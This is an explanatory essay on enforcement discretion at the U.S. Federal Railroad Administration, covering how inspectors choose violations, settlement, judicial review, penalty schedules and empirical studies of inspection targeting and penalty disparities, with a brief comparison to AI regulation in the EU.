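# Regulator discretion and negotiated penalties in safety enforcement

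## What happens between a safety defect and a fine

A safety regulator is a government agency that enforces rules meant to prevent accidents, such as limits on how far apart two rails may spread or how long a train crew may work. When a company breaks one of these rules, the agency can usually impose a civil penalty, which is a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. But inspectors let most violations go with a warning, the agency's lawyers drop some of the rest, and the company bargains over the fine for those that remain. Enforcement discretion is the agency's freedom to choose which violations to pursue, how to pursue them, and how much to fine the company.

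Railroads in the United States are an unusually clear example of this process because their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), publishes counts and dollar amounts for nearly every stage. The FRA is part of the Department of Transportation and enforces safety rules for both railroads and companies that ship hazardous materials by rail.

### From the inspection to the demand letter

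The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) describes the sequence in *Railroad Safety Enforcement Procedures*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FRA employs over 300 inspectors, and participating states supply about 200 more. They check cars, locomotives, track and signals, watch crews at work, and investigate hundreds of complaints a year. An inspector who finds a condition or an act that breaks a rule records it as a defect on an inspection report, and the company gets a copy. A defect serves as a warning and carries no fine. Before the next routine inspection of the same place, inspectors read the old reports and pay special attention to the problems they list.

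For a small share of defects, the inspector decides that a fine is the best way to get compliance and writes a separate violation report, with the evidence attached. This is called a recommended violation, and the inspector does not impose the fine. A specialist at the district office first reads the report, has the inspector correct any technical flaws, and checks that the recommendation fits what FRA does elsewhere in similar circumstances.

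The report then goes to the lawyers in FRA's Office of the Chief Counsel, who consider whether the evidence would support the charge and may decline to proceed. If they go ahead, they choose a penalty using FRA's published guidelines and send the company a demand letter. The letter lists the rule, the alleged facts, the highest penalty the law allows and the penalty FRA proposes, which is called the initial assessment.

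In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Enforcement Report*, which covers October 2024 to September 2025, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Who acts | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Federal and state inspectors | 70,646 inspection reports |
| Defect | Inspector | 269,141 defects |
| Recommended violation | Inspector, then district specialist | 6,761 recommended violations |
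| Legal review | Chief Counsel's lawyers | 75 violation reports declined |
| Demand letter | Chief Counsel's lawyers | 4,977 violations, $34.7 million demanded |
| Settlement or final order | Lawyers and technical experts for both sides | 3,909 cases closed for $21.1 million |
| Referral for a lawsuit | Attorney General | None |

The rows count one year's work and do not follow the same cases from top to bottom. Some of the cases that FRA closed in September 2025, for example, have 2022 case numbers. Even so, the steepest drop is clearly at the inspection stage, where inspectors recommended a fine for about one defect in forty. Inspectors in the field therefore exercise most of the discretion in this system.

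### Settlement and payment

After receiving the demand letter, the railroad investigates the charge. A large railroad then usually meets FRA in a settlement conference, where lawyers and technical experts from both sides review all the case files accumulated since the last conference. The railroad may argue that no violation occurred, that the evidence is weak, or that it has since retrained its staff and deserves a lower penalty. Small railroads tend to negotiate by email or telephone, one case at a time. FRA's lawyers can dismiss a charge or reduce the penalty, but they may not go below the statutory minimum for any violation they don't dismiss. FRA insists that the company correct the underlying fault before any settlement. The two sides put the agreed penalties in writing, and payment is generally due within 30 days.

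FRA's list of closed cases includes BNSF 2024-038(SA), a case against one of the largest American freight railroads. The suffix marks a charge under the rules on brakes and safety appliances (the ladders, handholds, couplers and similar fittings on railroad cars). The case involved one violation, for which FRA first demanded $5,000. FRA also put the provable amount, the part of the demand it thought it could sustain in court, at $5,000. BNSF settled for $3,750 on 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year.

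The lawyers thought they could win the whole sum but accepted a quarter less. That discount was unremarkable in a year when companies paid about 69 percent of what FRA first asked. At least seven other BNSF cases under the same rules (numbers 044, 048, 052, 056, 060, 062 and 064 of the 2024 series) have identical figures and the same date, which suggests the two sides settled them as a batch. FRA's list gives no description of the fault and no reason for the discount. BNSF may have earned it with better training or repairs, or a quarter may have been the usual discount.

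The main threat to companies that refused to settle used to be a Justice Department lawsuit. The U.S. Code's 2024 text on safety appliances lets the Secretary of Transportation compromise a penalty after weighing the gravity of the violation and the violator's culpability, history and ability to pay. If the Secretary does not compromise the penalty, it must go to the Attorney General for collection. Congress changed the general railroad penalty provision in 2021, and the U.S. Code's *Chapter 201 general violations* now requires FRA to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before finding a violation. The company can still settle without a formal order.

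In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration issued procedures for using this new authority. A company has 60 days from the demand letter to pay, respond informally (in writing or at a conference) or request a hearing. If it does nothing, FRA may treat the allegations as true and set the penalty. At a hearing, an officer designated by the Chief Counsel's office hears the evidence, and FRA must prove the facts it alleges. Either side may appeal to the head of the agency. If the company still does not pay, the Attorney General can sue to collect, and the judge in that suit may not reconsider the amount. In principle, this strengthens FRA's position in negotiations, since it no longer depends on the Justice Department to get a disputed charge decided.

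Outside auditors usually review enforcement years later and have no power over any single case. The main auditor of federal agencies is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Its staff compare files across inspectors and regions, which a company contesting its own fine or a lawyer checking one report has little reason to do.

### What courts will and will not review

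The legal basis for this forbearance is mostly a rule limiting what courts can review. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue over most decisions by federal agencies, including failures to act, but it exempts matters "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a refusal to enforce falls under that exemption. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

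Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. His main reason was that an agency is better placed than a court to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether the agency would win, and whether its staff have something more urgent to do. He added that an agency that declines to act coerces nobody, so a court has less to protect. He also compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive branch.

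Congress can override the presumption by writing guidelines into the statute that limit an agency's choices. Rehnquist's example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a union election case in which the law required the Secretary of Labor to sue whenever an investigation found probable cause. In a footnote, he left open whether courts could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounts to an abdication of the agency's duties. Justice Brennan listed other situations he thought the decision did not cover, including refusals that violate constitutional rights and refusals made in return for a bribe. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals like any other agency action, while deferring to the agency unless something suggested abuse.

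Railroads were a harder case, because Congress had made the penalties mandatory in its wording. In *Railway Labor Executives Association v. Dole* (1985), a labor organization and a railroad employee sued the Secretary of Transportation over a plan, submitted to Congress in December 1981, that stressed cooperation with railroads. They alleged that injuries had risen since then and asked the court to compel a penalty for each violation that inspectors detected. Their evidence on injuries was thin, almost all of it affidavits from their own lawyers, who reported having more injury cases than before. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that the statutes "require a penalty each time an inspector finds a violation" but still ruled for the government.

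The judges gave two grounds. First, a court could not remedy the injury, because nobody knew how many accidents a given number of inspectors would prevent, and a judge could not sensibly write and supervise an enforcement manual. Second, under *Heckler*, they found nothing in the railroad laws to indicate that Congress wanted courts to review FRA's choices. The plaintiffs had alleged that the Secretary was directing inspectors not to assess penalties when they found violations, and Judge Schroeder, dissenting in part, would have sent the case back to find out whether that amounted to abdication.

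Her objection has some force. The word "shall" helped make the Secretary's decision reviewable in court in the union election case, and the majority did not discuss that case or explain why similar language did not have the same effect here. The best answer is probably that the election law spelled out when the Secretary had to sue, while the railroad laws paired the command to impose penalties with a power to compromise them. Congress has not settled the question. When it reorganized the railroad statutes in 1994, it kept the word "shall", and the official notes say that the word has the same meaning as before and refer readers to *Dole* for the dispute over that meaning.

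A company that FRA fines gets notice, an optional hearing, and an appeal within the agency, but a track worker who thinks FRA let a railroad off too lightly will ordinarily fail in court. A court might step in if the statute sets firm enforcement guidelines, or if the agency claims it has no jurisdiction, breaches constitutional rights, or adopts a policy of abdicating its duties outright. The strength of this last exception is unsettled. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, contrasts the Supreme Court's descriptions of prosecutorial discretion as "absolute" with its warnings that agencies may not disregard their statutory responsibilities, and finds the basis of the doctrine unclear.

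### The arguments over discretion

One argument for discretion is the number of defects. If the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had sought a fine for every defect in fiscal 2025, its lawyers would have had about forty times as many recommendations to process, and railroads would have had forty times as many to contest. Defects also differ in risk. FRA typically starts by seeking $19,600 for a car left too close to a neighboring track, where a passing train could sideswipe it, and asks much less for some other breaches. And rule writers cannot foresee every setting in which a rule will apply. *Prosecutorial Discretion of Enforcement Attorneys*, a rule FRA published in April 2026, gives the example of a car left too close to a track that has been out of service for years, with the switch leading to it locked and spiked. The railroad has broken the rule, but no train can reach that track.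 FRA calls this a technical violation, one that raises no practical safety issue, and its lawyers may dismiss it.

Critics of this discretion worry that similar companies get different treatment and that outsiders cannot see it happen. GAO's *Weaknesses in FRA's Enforcement Program* found that inspectors took different action against railroads with the same types of defects, and that FRA did not cite one railroad for any track violations from 1985 to 1989. Those findings are old, but the complaint came up again when FRA proposed the 2026 rule at the request of the railroads' trade association. The rail union SMART-TD warned that large carriers could "argue away infractions" and asked for a narrow definition of a technical violation and a public report of each dismissal. FRA refused the definition to keep its flexibility, and the separate reports because of their cost, though it said that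 dismissals would appear in its annual report. *Rail Regulator Sides With Industry on Prosecutorial Discretion* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quoted a critic who accused the agency of protecting corporations. FRA answered that the rule only records what its lawyers already did. That may well be true, but it will do little to reassure anyone who distrusted the existing practice, and the courts will not hear the complaint. The BNSF case is a small example of the problem, since readers of the list cannot tell whether a discount was deserved or habitual.

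Regulators of advanced AI now have to make the same choices. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, received its first enforcement powers in 2026. Breaches are likely to range from a late document to a serious danger, and legislators wrote the providers' duties before the newest models existed. Officials will need a way to decide which breaches deserve only a warning, how much to reduce a fine for a prompt repair, and how much of their reasoning to publish.

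## How inspectors choose which defects to report as violations

Inspectors recommended a civil penalty for only 2.5 percent of the defects they recorded in fiscal 2025. A single inspector in a rail yard or beside a track usually makes that choice, using FRA's criteria.

### The criteria

FRA's enforcement policy, which appears in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations) as Appendix A to Part 209, has seven criteria for recommending a penalty:

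1. how serious the condition or act is in itself
2. how much danger it poses in the immediate circumstances
3. any harm it has already caused
4. how well the company is complying in general, judging by the whole inspection
5. the company's recent record under the same rules, especially at that location
6. whether another remedy, from a warning up to an emergency order, would suit the facts better
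7. anything else that the circumstances make relevant

FRA does not weight the seven criteria, and the last is broad enough to cover almost any consideration. Two careful inspectors could apply all seven and still disagree about whether to report the same cracked rail joint as a violation.

Inspectors have less choice over track defects. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026), a guide for field inspectors, lists situations in which they should recommend a penalty by default. These include a follow-up visit showing that the railroad never properly fixed a recorded defect, a rail that the railroad's own testing found defective and nobody dealt with, a pattern of similar faults within one supervisor's territory, and switch points so worn that they could easily derail a train. The inspector should recommend a penalty in these cases unless the district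 track specialist agrees that special circumstances, such as an immediate and thorough repair or a steep fall in traffic, justify not doing so. The agency also reminds inspectors that they exercise its discretion, not their own, and reserves the power to overrule them.

A railroad is strictly liable for most violations, so FRA need not show that anyone at the company knew about the fault. But under the track standards, FRA must show that the owner knew of the defect or would have known with reasonable care. A rotten crosstie is good evidence because ties decay slowly, so a tie that is bad today was probably bad when the railroad last inspected it. Rust on the broken face of a joint bar (the steel piece that bolts two rails together) likewise suggests that the break is old.

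A fresh break with no such signs is much harder to charge as a violation. The inspector can record it as a defect, which puts the railroad on notice, and come back later. If the fault is still there and trains are still running over it, the inspector can prove the railroad knew about it. Some track defects that look like forgiven violations are therefore the first step in a possible penalty case.

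### The alternatives to a fine

FRA's track manual ranks five enforcement tools by severity: the defect report, the violation report recommending a penalty, the special notice for repairs, the compliance order and the emergency order. Inspectors can combine them.

The special notice for repairs ranks above a fine. It lowers the official class of a stretch of track, which limits train speeds there until the railroad finishes the repairs. The ranking makes sense because companies that closed cases in fiscal 2025 paid an average of about $4,100 per violation, often long after the inspection, whereas a speed restriction disrupts traffic right away. An inspector fills in the notice on site and hands it to a railroad official, without waiting for FRA's lawyers. FRA advises inspectors to consider a notice when a railroad refuses to make repairs or keeps breaking the same rules, and to consult the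 district specialist beforehand or immediately afterward.

Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Appeals* (2010) rule, a railroad that disputes one of these notices can have a different inspector reexamine the track immediately. The head of the agency must approve any use of the two most severe enforcement tools, so an inspector who finds an imminent danger can report it and press the railroad to act, but cannot order it to stop running trains.

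Inspectors can also pursue an individual employee or manager. FRA can fine individuals only for willful violations, meaning intentional acts by someone who knew the law or recklessly disregarded it. Milder options include an informal warning and a warning letter from the agency's lawyers. Inspectors can also recommend the harsher step of barring the person from safety-sensitive work. In fiscal 2025, FRA served six people with notices proposing a bar or suspension.

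The 2.5 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of leniency. It counts only recommended penalties, so an inspector who slowed every train on a line without seeking a fine would look lenient.

### Why the rate differs between railroads

The Federal Railroad Administration publishes counts of defects and recommended violations for each of the seven largest (Class I) railroads, and totals for the mid-sized (Class II) and small (Class III) ones. The percentages below are based on those counts. The last column is the share of inspection reports in which the inspector recommended at least one penalty.

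| Railroad | Defects | Recommended violations | Violations as share of defects | Reports with any recommended violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 51,987 | 2,309 | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Amtrak | 1,614 | 68 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Canadian Pacific Kansas City | 12,805 | 315 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| BNSF | 42,141 | 854 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Norfolk Southern | 33,851 | 647 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| CSX | 35,359 | 518 | 1.5% | 4.2% |
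| Canadian National | 11,542 | 165 | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Class II railroads | 4,472 | 63 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Class III railroads | 55,652 | 832 | 1.5% | 2.9% |

A defect on Union Pacific was about three times as likely to lead to a recommended penalty as one on Canadian National. Union Pacific had 19 percent of all defects and 34 percent of all recommended violations. If inspectors had recommended penalties for its defects at the other six large railroads' combined rate of 1.9 percent, they would have recommended about 970 instead of 2,309.

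The gap is smaller in the last column. Inspectors recommended at least one penalty in 6.9 percent of their Union Pacific reports and 5.3 percent of their Canadian National reports, a difference of less than a third. Two other differences account for most of the threefold gap. When inspectors recommended penalties, they averaged 2.6 per report at Union Pacific and 1.5 at Canadian National. They also recorded more defects per report at Canadian National (5.6 against 4.1), which lowers its percentage. A few large audits that each turned up dozens of violations could account for a good part of Union Pacific's higher average.

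The gap could also arise from differences in the kinds of defects, even if inspectors treat every railroad equally. Suppose inspectors everywhere recommend a penalty for 10 percent of serious defects and 1 percent of minor ones. If 38 percent of a railroad's defects were serious, its overall rate would be 4.4 percent. If 5 percent were serious, the rate would be just under 1.5 percent. BNSF and Norfolk Southern have almost the same rate, but inspectors might still be treating one of them more harshly for the same defects.

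FRA's report lists 1,942 recommended violations of the safety appliance rules and only 384 of the track standards. It doesn't give the number of defects found under each set of rules, so readers can't tell whether inspectors are more lenient on track, find fewer track defects, or have trouble proving that the railroad knew about them.

Under FRA's criteria, inspectors are also supposed to be harder on a railroad with a poor recent record, so a higher rate at Union Pacific might show the policy working as FRA intended. But a railroad's record consists partly of what earlier inspectors chose to write down, so that explanation needs checking. A strict inspector gives a railroad a bad record, which the next inspector can cite as a reason to be strict.

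Three breakdowns would do most to settle the matter:

- By defect type. Comparing the same fault under the same rule, in similar traffic and at similar speeds, removes the effect of one railroad having more serious defects than another.
- By region. If one office recommends penalties for 5 percent of a given defect and its neighbor for 1 percent, for the same railroad, the railroad's overall conduct is an unlikely cause.
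- By inspector. Where several inspectors cover the same territory, differences among them mostly reflect the inspectors, provided their managers do not send the strict ones to the worst sites.

FRA already has most of the data, since every inspection report includes the company, the place, the date and the defects. The analysis would also need to separate first-time defects from repeats.

Until 2020, eight regional offices of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) ran inspections, including the daily review of inspection reports. The agency then moved to nine Safety Management Teams and put more emphasis on patterns across each major railroad's national operations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Enforcement Report*. That should help inspectors see that a fault in Texas matches one in Nebraska. But to the extent that different teams deal with different railroads, a strict team and a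 badly run railroad would look the same in the table above.

In 2013, GAO made a similar comparison of the four regions of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. It found that the number of minor findings per reactor differed widely among the regions and that the commission had not worked out why. GAO recommended that it do so. The comparison has the same limit as the railroad table, since reactors differ in age, design and management. But every region was supposed to apply the same inspection program, and unless the commission can explain the difference, it cannot assure plant owners or neighbors that a plant's region doesn't affect its inspection results.

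### Whether officials pick the right targets

Inspectors and their managers also decide where to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, that tested how well officials make that choice. The state's environmental regulator, which took part in the experiment, had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required.

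*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from the research center J-PAL, describes an experiment with 960 high-polluting plants in three districts. Researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the usual regime. Each plant in the first group got one guaranteed inspection at the start of the year and a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, for an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants got the added visits. Plants in the first group received more than twice as many inspections as those in the second.

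Extra inspections of plants in India barely reduced pollution. Plants that would have been slightly over the legal limit moved slightly under it, and the rest changed little. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' plain-language account of the study in Microeconomic Insights, explains why. The extra visits found many more plants at one or two times the limit but no more at five or ten times, because the regulator was already visiting the worst polluters. Since the regulator punished only extreme cases, sometimes by closing a plant, a typical plant could expect no penalty however often inspectors came.

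To estimate how much the regulator's choice of which plants to inspect reduced pollution, the researchers then built a model in which the regulator has a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction. Using the experimental data, they estimated that half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

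That last figure is the main evidence for discretion, but it comes from the model. The experiment compared extra random inspections with no extra inspections, and did not test extra inspections that the regulator could direct as it liked. The finding that random visits turned up no additional extreme polluters is direct evidence, and it fits the model. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information. It judged a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about 30 minutes each, so its targeting was good only compared with random selection.

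For railroads, the study supports letting officials choose where to inspect much more than it supports letting them choose which violations to overlook. Plants in Gujarat had little reason to run their pollution controls because the regulator did nothing about moderate violations, and the study recommends penalties that are milder but more certain. FRA's fines are mild but far from certain, since only one defect in forty leads to one. Even without a fine, a defect report gives the railroad a written warning, and an inspector will probably check the same spot again.

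The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, could prevent more injuries by changing how it chooses workplaces to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines a program in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries at the workplace over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent. The paper uses machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and that rule is much easier to explain to the public.

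### What managers can do about inconsistency

A detailed manual is the cheapest remedy for unequal treatment. In 1991, after GAO complained of such treatment, FRA was already revising its manual to give inspectors fuller guidance on discretion. The current track manual lists default penalties and requires inspectors who depart from the list to talk to a specialist. However, the list covers the easy cases. FRA admits that it is incomplete, and much of the disagreement will be about defects that are not on it. A longer list would settle more of these cases but would also produce more penalties for harmless breaches, like the car left beside a disused track. A manual also binds inspectors only as far as supervisors enforce it, since FRA states that outsiders cannot use it to challenge a decision.

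At FRA, a district specialist reads every recommended penalty, and a railroad can appeal a special notice, but nobody routinely checks decisions to leave a defect as a warning, except in the default situations for track. Checking all of them would be impossible, since there were about 262,000 in fiscal 2025. Checking a random 1 percent would be feasible but substantial work, at about 2,600 decisions a year compared with the 3,431 inspection reports in which inspectors recommended penalties. Also, if inspectors must write up evidence to recommend a penalty and justify any decision not to, the easiest option is not to record the defect. Supervisors would then need to watch for inspectors whose defect counts suddenly drop.

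Rotating inspectors keeps them from growing too used to a site or too friendly with the people who run it. The economists Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations than those returning to it, partly because they looked with fresher eyes. But a rail line takes much longer to learn than a kitchen. FRA says it relies heavily on its field inspectors' knowledge of particular territories and operations, and an inspector new to a line may not know which bridge approach sinks every spring. Rotation also adds travel. A compromise is to have a second inspector visit each territory every year or two without reassigning the first.

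Random assignment is the best way to measure inconsistency, but using it for every visit is the most wasteful way to run inspections. The Gujarat estimate gives a rough idea of how much benefit would be lost. If a targeted inspection does three times as much good as a random one, switching a tenth of all inspections from targeted to random would lose about 7 percent of the total benefit. The true loss would probably be smaller, because managers could give up their least promising visits first. The agency would also learn how common violations are at sites nobody suspects, which it cannot learn from targeted inspections.

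FRA could also keep its current targeting and randomize only which inspector makes each visit. Over enough visits, inspectors in the same district would see a similar mix of sites, so large differences in how often they recommended penalties for the same defect would be hard to attribute to the railroads. The main drawbacks, as with rotation, would be travel and lost local knowledge, and the agency could limit both by randomizing only among inspectors who already work near one another.

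## How the opening penalty is set, and when a violation is dropped

FRA publishes penalty schedules, which list the amount it will ordinarily demand for breaking each rule. Its lawyers start from the listed amount when they set the opening demand, but they can depart from it or drop the charge.

### The listed amounts

Each line of a schedule lists a rule, with one amount for an ordinary violation and another for a willful one. The schedules are statements of policy, so FRA can change them without asking for public comment, and its lawyers can demand a different sum when the facts justify it.

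Penalties must stay within legal limits. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Updated Civil Penalty Schedules and Guidelines* (2023) lists a minimum of $1,052 per violation and an ordinary maximum of $34,401. A higher maximum of $137,603 applied only when gross negligence or a pattern of repeated violations had caused an injury, a death or an imminent hazard. The ordinary maximum has since risen to about $36,400. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown kept federal statisticians from producing the price data needed for the annual increase, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

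By law, each day that a violation continues is a separate violation, and FRA may put several counts in one case. FRA could therefore demand $58,800 for a car left too close to a neighboring track for three days, at $19,600 a day.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) typically halves the listed penalty for small companies, according to its *Civil Penalties Schedules & Guidelines*. The agency's *Final Policy Statement Concerning Small Entities Subject to the Railroad Safety Laws* extends small-company treatment to Class III railroads, to shippers and contractors with revenues of up to $20 million a year, and to commuter railroads and local governments that serve no more than 50,000 people. Halving the lowest listed penalties can put them below the legal minimum. In 2023, half of a $2,000 penalty would have been $1,000, which was $52 below that minimum.

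The discount for small railroads is hard to see in the average penalty FRA demanded per violation in fiscal 2025, which was about $7,100 for Class III railroads and $7,300 for the seven largest. Small railroads may break rules with higher listed penalties, or FRA may apply some of the discount after it sends the demand letter.

### The 2023 revision

Before March 2023, FRA had last revised its schedules line by line in 1988. Over those years the ordinary maximum rose from $10,000 to $34,401, but FRA left many of the listed amounts unchanged. Some had fallen below the legal minimum. For example, FRA listed $1,000 for an ordinary violation of the track inspection records rule, when the law required at least $1,052.

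FRA doubled every amount in its penalty schedules for violations on or after 8 March 2023, citing inflation. McDowell and Rifkind (2023), two lawyers in private practice, noted in *Federal Railroad Administration Updates Civil Penalty Schedules and Guidelines* that the change also followed calls for higher penalties after several prominent derailments. A train had derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Consumer prices were roughly two and a half times their 1988 level, so doubling did not bring the oldest amounts back to their original value.

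In April 2024, FRA raised the amounts by another 3.2 percent and rounded them to the nearest $100. Together, the two increases turn a pre-2023 penalty of $9,500 into the $19,600 for the badly placed car.

Doubling every amount kept them in the same proportion to each other, including any that were out of line with the danger. FRA had twice proposed to fix this, in 2006 and again in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Revised Proposal for Revisions to the Schedules of Civil Penalties* (2010), by sorting violations into five levels of severity. The levels ran from A, where a violation was extremely likely to lead to an accident, to E, where it did not materially raise the chance of one. The 2006 version listed $8,500 for an ordinary violation at Level A and $1,500 at Level E.

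Sorting the rules into levels took a lot of judgment. In 2006, FRA put denying inspectors access to accident records at Level A. In 2010, it moved this violation to Level D, reasoning that a refusal would only slightly raise the chance of an accident. Accident risk is a sensible measure for a brake or a rail, but it works less well for records, because inspectors use them to find other violations and a low penalty makes it cheap for a railroad to hide those violations. FRA had still not adopted the scale when it chose the uniform doubling in 2023.

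### Legal review

The Federal Railroad Administration generally keeps a penalty for every recommended violation that it can legally sustain, even if the company has since fixed the fault. In fiscal 2025, its lawyers declined 75 violation reports, less than 2 percent, and opened 4,005 cases, each based on a single report. The agency demanded an average of about $7,000 for each of the 4,977 violations in those cases.

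Union Pacific accounted for 36 of the 75 declined reports but only 23 percent of the cases. The lawyers declined almost 4 percent of the reports against it, about three times the rate for everyone else, and none of those against CSX, Canadian National or Amtrak. Inspectors had also recommended penalties for an unusually large share of Union Pacific's defects, so some of the extra recommendations may have rested on weaker evidence. But the declined reports would explain very little of that large share, because at Union Pacific's average of 1.3 violations per case, they would contain only about 50 of its 2,309 recommended violations.

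Inspectors recommended 6,761 violations in fiscal 2025, 1,784 more than the lawyers assessed. The 75 declined reports do not account for this difference, since they would have to contain about 24 violations each. Some recommendations were probably still waiting for review at the end of the year. The lawyers may also have combined several defects into one count, which lowers the demand without showing up as a dropped violation. FRA's totals do not show how much each of these contributed.

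FRA can still drop a charge after the demand letter. In the cases it closed in fiscal 2025, it gave up about 6 percent of what it had first demanded, mostly because companies raised legal defenses. A successful defense usually means that no violation occurred or that FRA cannot prove one. FRA's April 2026 rule concerns violations that did occur but that its lawyers choose to drop.

### The 2026 rule on technical violations

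The idea for the rule came from the industry. In April 2025, as part of the Trump administration's drive to cut regulation, the Department of Transportation asked the public which of its requirements it should change or repeal. The Association of American Railroads, in one of 955 replies, asked FRA to state in its enforcement policy that its lawyers may dismiss a technical violation. FRA proposed the change in July 2025 and made it final in April 2026.

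Only three organizations commented on the proposal. An association of small railroads supported it and asked FRA to mention its policy on small companies. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen accepted that FRA has discretion but objected that "practical safety issue", the phrase on which a dismissal depends, was undefined and would lead to confusion and uneven enforcement. The rail union SMART-TD opposed the proposal and asked for a narrow definition, a public report of each dismissal, and a review by rail labor of the categories of violation that FRA might dismiss.

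The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adopted the text as proposed, without a definition or separate reports. FRA would typically open at $19,600 for a car near a track that trains use. In its example of the car near a disused track, the railroad may pay nothing if FRA's lawyers call the violation technical. If they kept the charge, they could reduce the penalty, but not below the legal minimum of a little over $1,000. A railroad may care more about its record than about that last thousand dollars, since FRA considers past violations when handling new ones.

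This example is easy because anyone can check that the switch leading to the track is locked and spiked. The case would be harder if one train a week used the track, or if the railroad planned to reopen it next month. If FRA had written a definition, it would have had to decide such cases in advance. It had a fair reason to avoid that, since its rules range from handholds to paperwork and a single definition would fit some of them badly. But it could have given the unions much of what they wanted by publishing a dozen worked examples instead of one.

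FRA's argument that separate reports would cost too much is weaker, because the agency already lists every case it closes and adding a short code for the reason behind each dismissal would take little work. FRA may also have worried that railroads would cite published dismissals as precedents in later negotiations, but it did not give that as a reason.

FRA's claim that the rule only records existing practice is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its notice, in which it classed the rule as deregulatory, with total costs below zero, and promised companies relief from enforcement burdens. Presumably the rule can bring substantial relief only if FRA's lawyers dismiss more of these violations than they did before. The annual enforcement report could show whether they do, if FRA counts technical dismissals separately from charges it could not prove.

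### Fixed amounts or case-by-case judgment

The unions' worry about uneven enforcement is also an argument for fixed penalties. *Fines for breaking US pollution laws can vary widely among states*, an article in The Conversation based on ten years of federal data on water pollution penalties, objects that some companies pay far more than others for the same behavior. It also warns that companies may move to places with lenient enforcement.

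Fixed penalties might be fairer but less effective. Kang and Silveira tested this in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (2021), using wastewater treatment plants in California, where nine regional boards enforce pollution permits. State law sets a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious or frequently repeated violation. The boards' staff can set a higher penalty after considering the harm, the plant's conduct and its ability to pay. Board members can then change the staff's figure, and did so in 24 percent of penalty actions from 2009 to 2015.

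The study covers violations and penalties at 228 plants from 2000 to 2014. Plants with similar violations often paid different amounts. A plant might pay more because its regulator cares more about pollution, or because compliance is expensive there and a small fine would not change its behavior. To separate the two explanations, Kang and Silveira used a change in enforcement around 2006, when the state introduced a computer system for tracking violations and a statewide enforcement office. The share of violations that brought a penalty within four years doubled from 42 percent, and plants committed fewer violations. Assuming that the underlying costs of compliance had stayed the same, they could estimate those costs from how plants responded to the tougher penalties.

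They then estimated the regulators' priorities. Their model assumes that a regulator sets each plant's penalties to minimize the expected value of this sum:

harm from violations + ψ × penalties + the plant's compliance costs

The harm is the harm as the regulator sees it. The symbol ψ (psi) stands for what it costs the regulator, in administrative work and political trouble, to impose one more dollar of penalty. With these estimates, Kang and Silveira simulated other policies and compared them with what the regulators were doing before 2006:

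| Simulated policy | Change in average violations | Change in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The same penalty schedule for every plant | −6% | +1% |
| A flat amount per violation, which can differ between plants | −6% | +16% |
| A regulator who values compliance highly and finds fines almost costless to impose | −51% | +77% |

They also simulated giving every plant a regulator with the same priorities. The spread in penalties shrank by only 11 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They concluded that most of the differences in penalties came from differences in plants' compliance costs.

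They object to a single schedule mostly because, although average violations would fall by 6 percent, large plants and plants that pose a high threat to water quality would tend to commit more. They also found that penalties adjusted to each plant could achieve the same reduction with 2.5 percent less in fines.

Someone who mainly wants fewer violations could read the first row of the table as support for fixed penalties. The case for discretion depends partly on treating fines as costly to impose. In the model, the median cost before 2006 was about 86 cents per dollar of penalty, while the staff costs that boards recorded averaged 1.5 cents. The remainder reflects whatever else made regulators reluctant to fine. That might be a reasonable concern for a small town's budget, or it might be corruption or a lack of dedication, and Kang and Silveira acknowledge they cannot tell which. The third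 row is their upper limit on how many violations corruption or a lack of dedication could explain.

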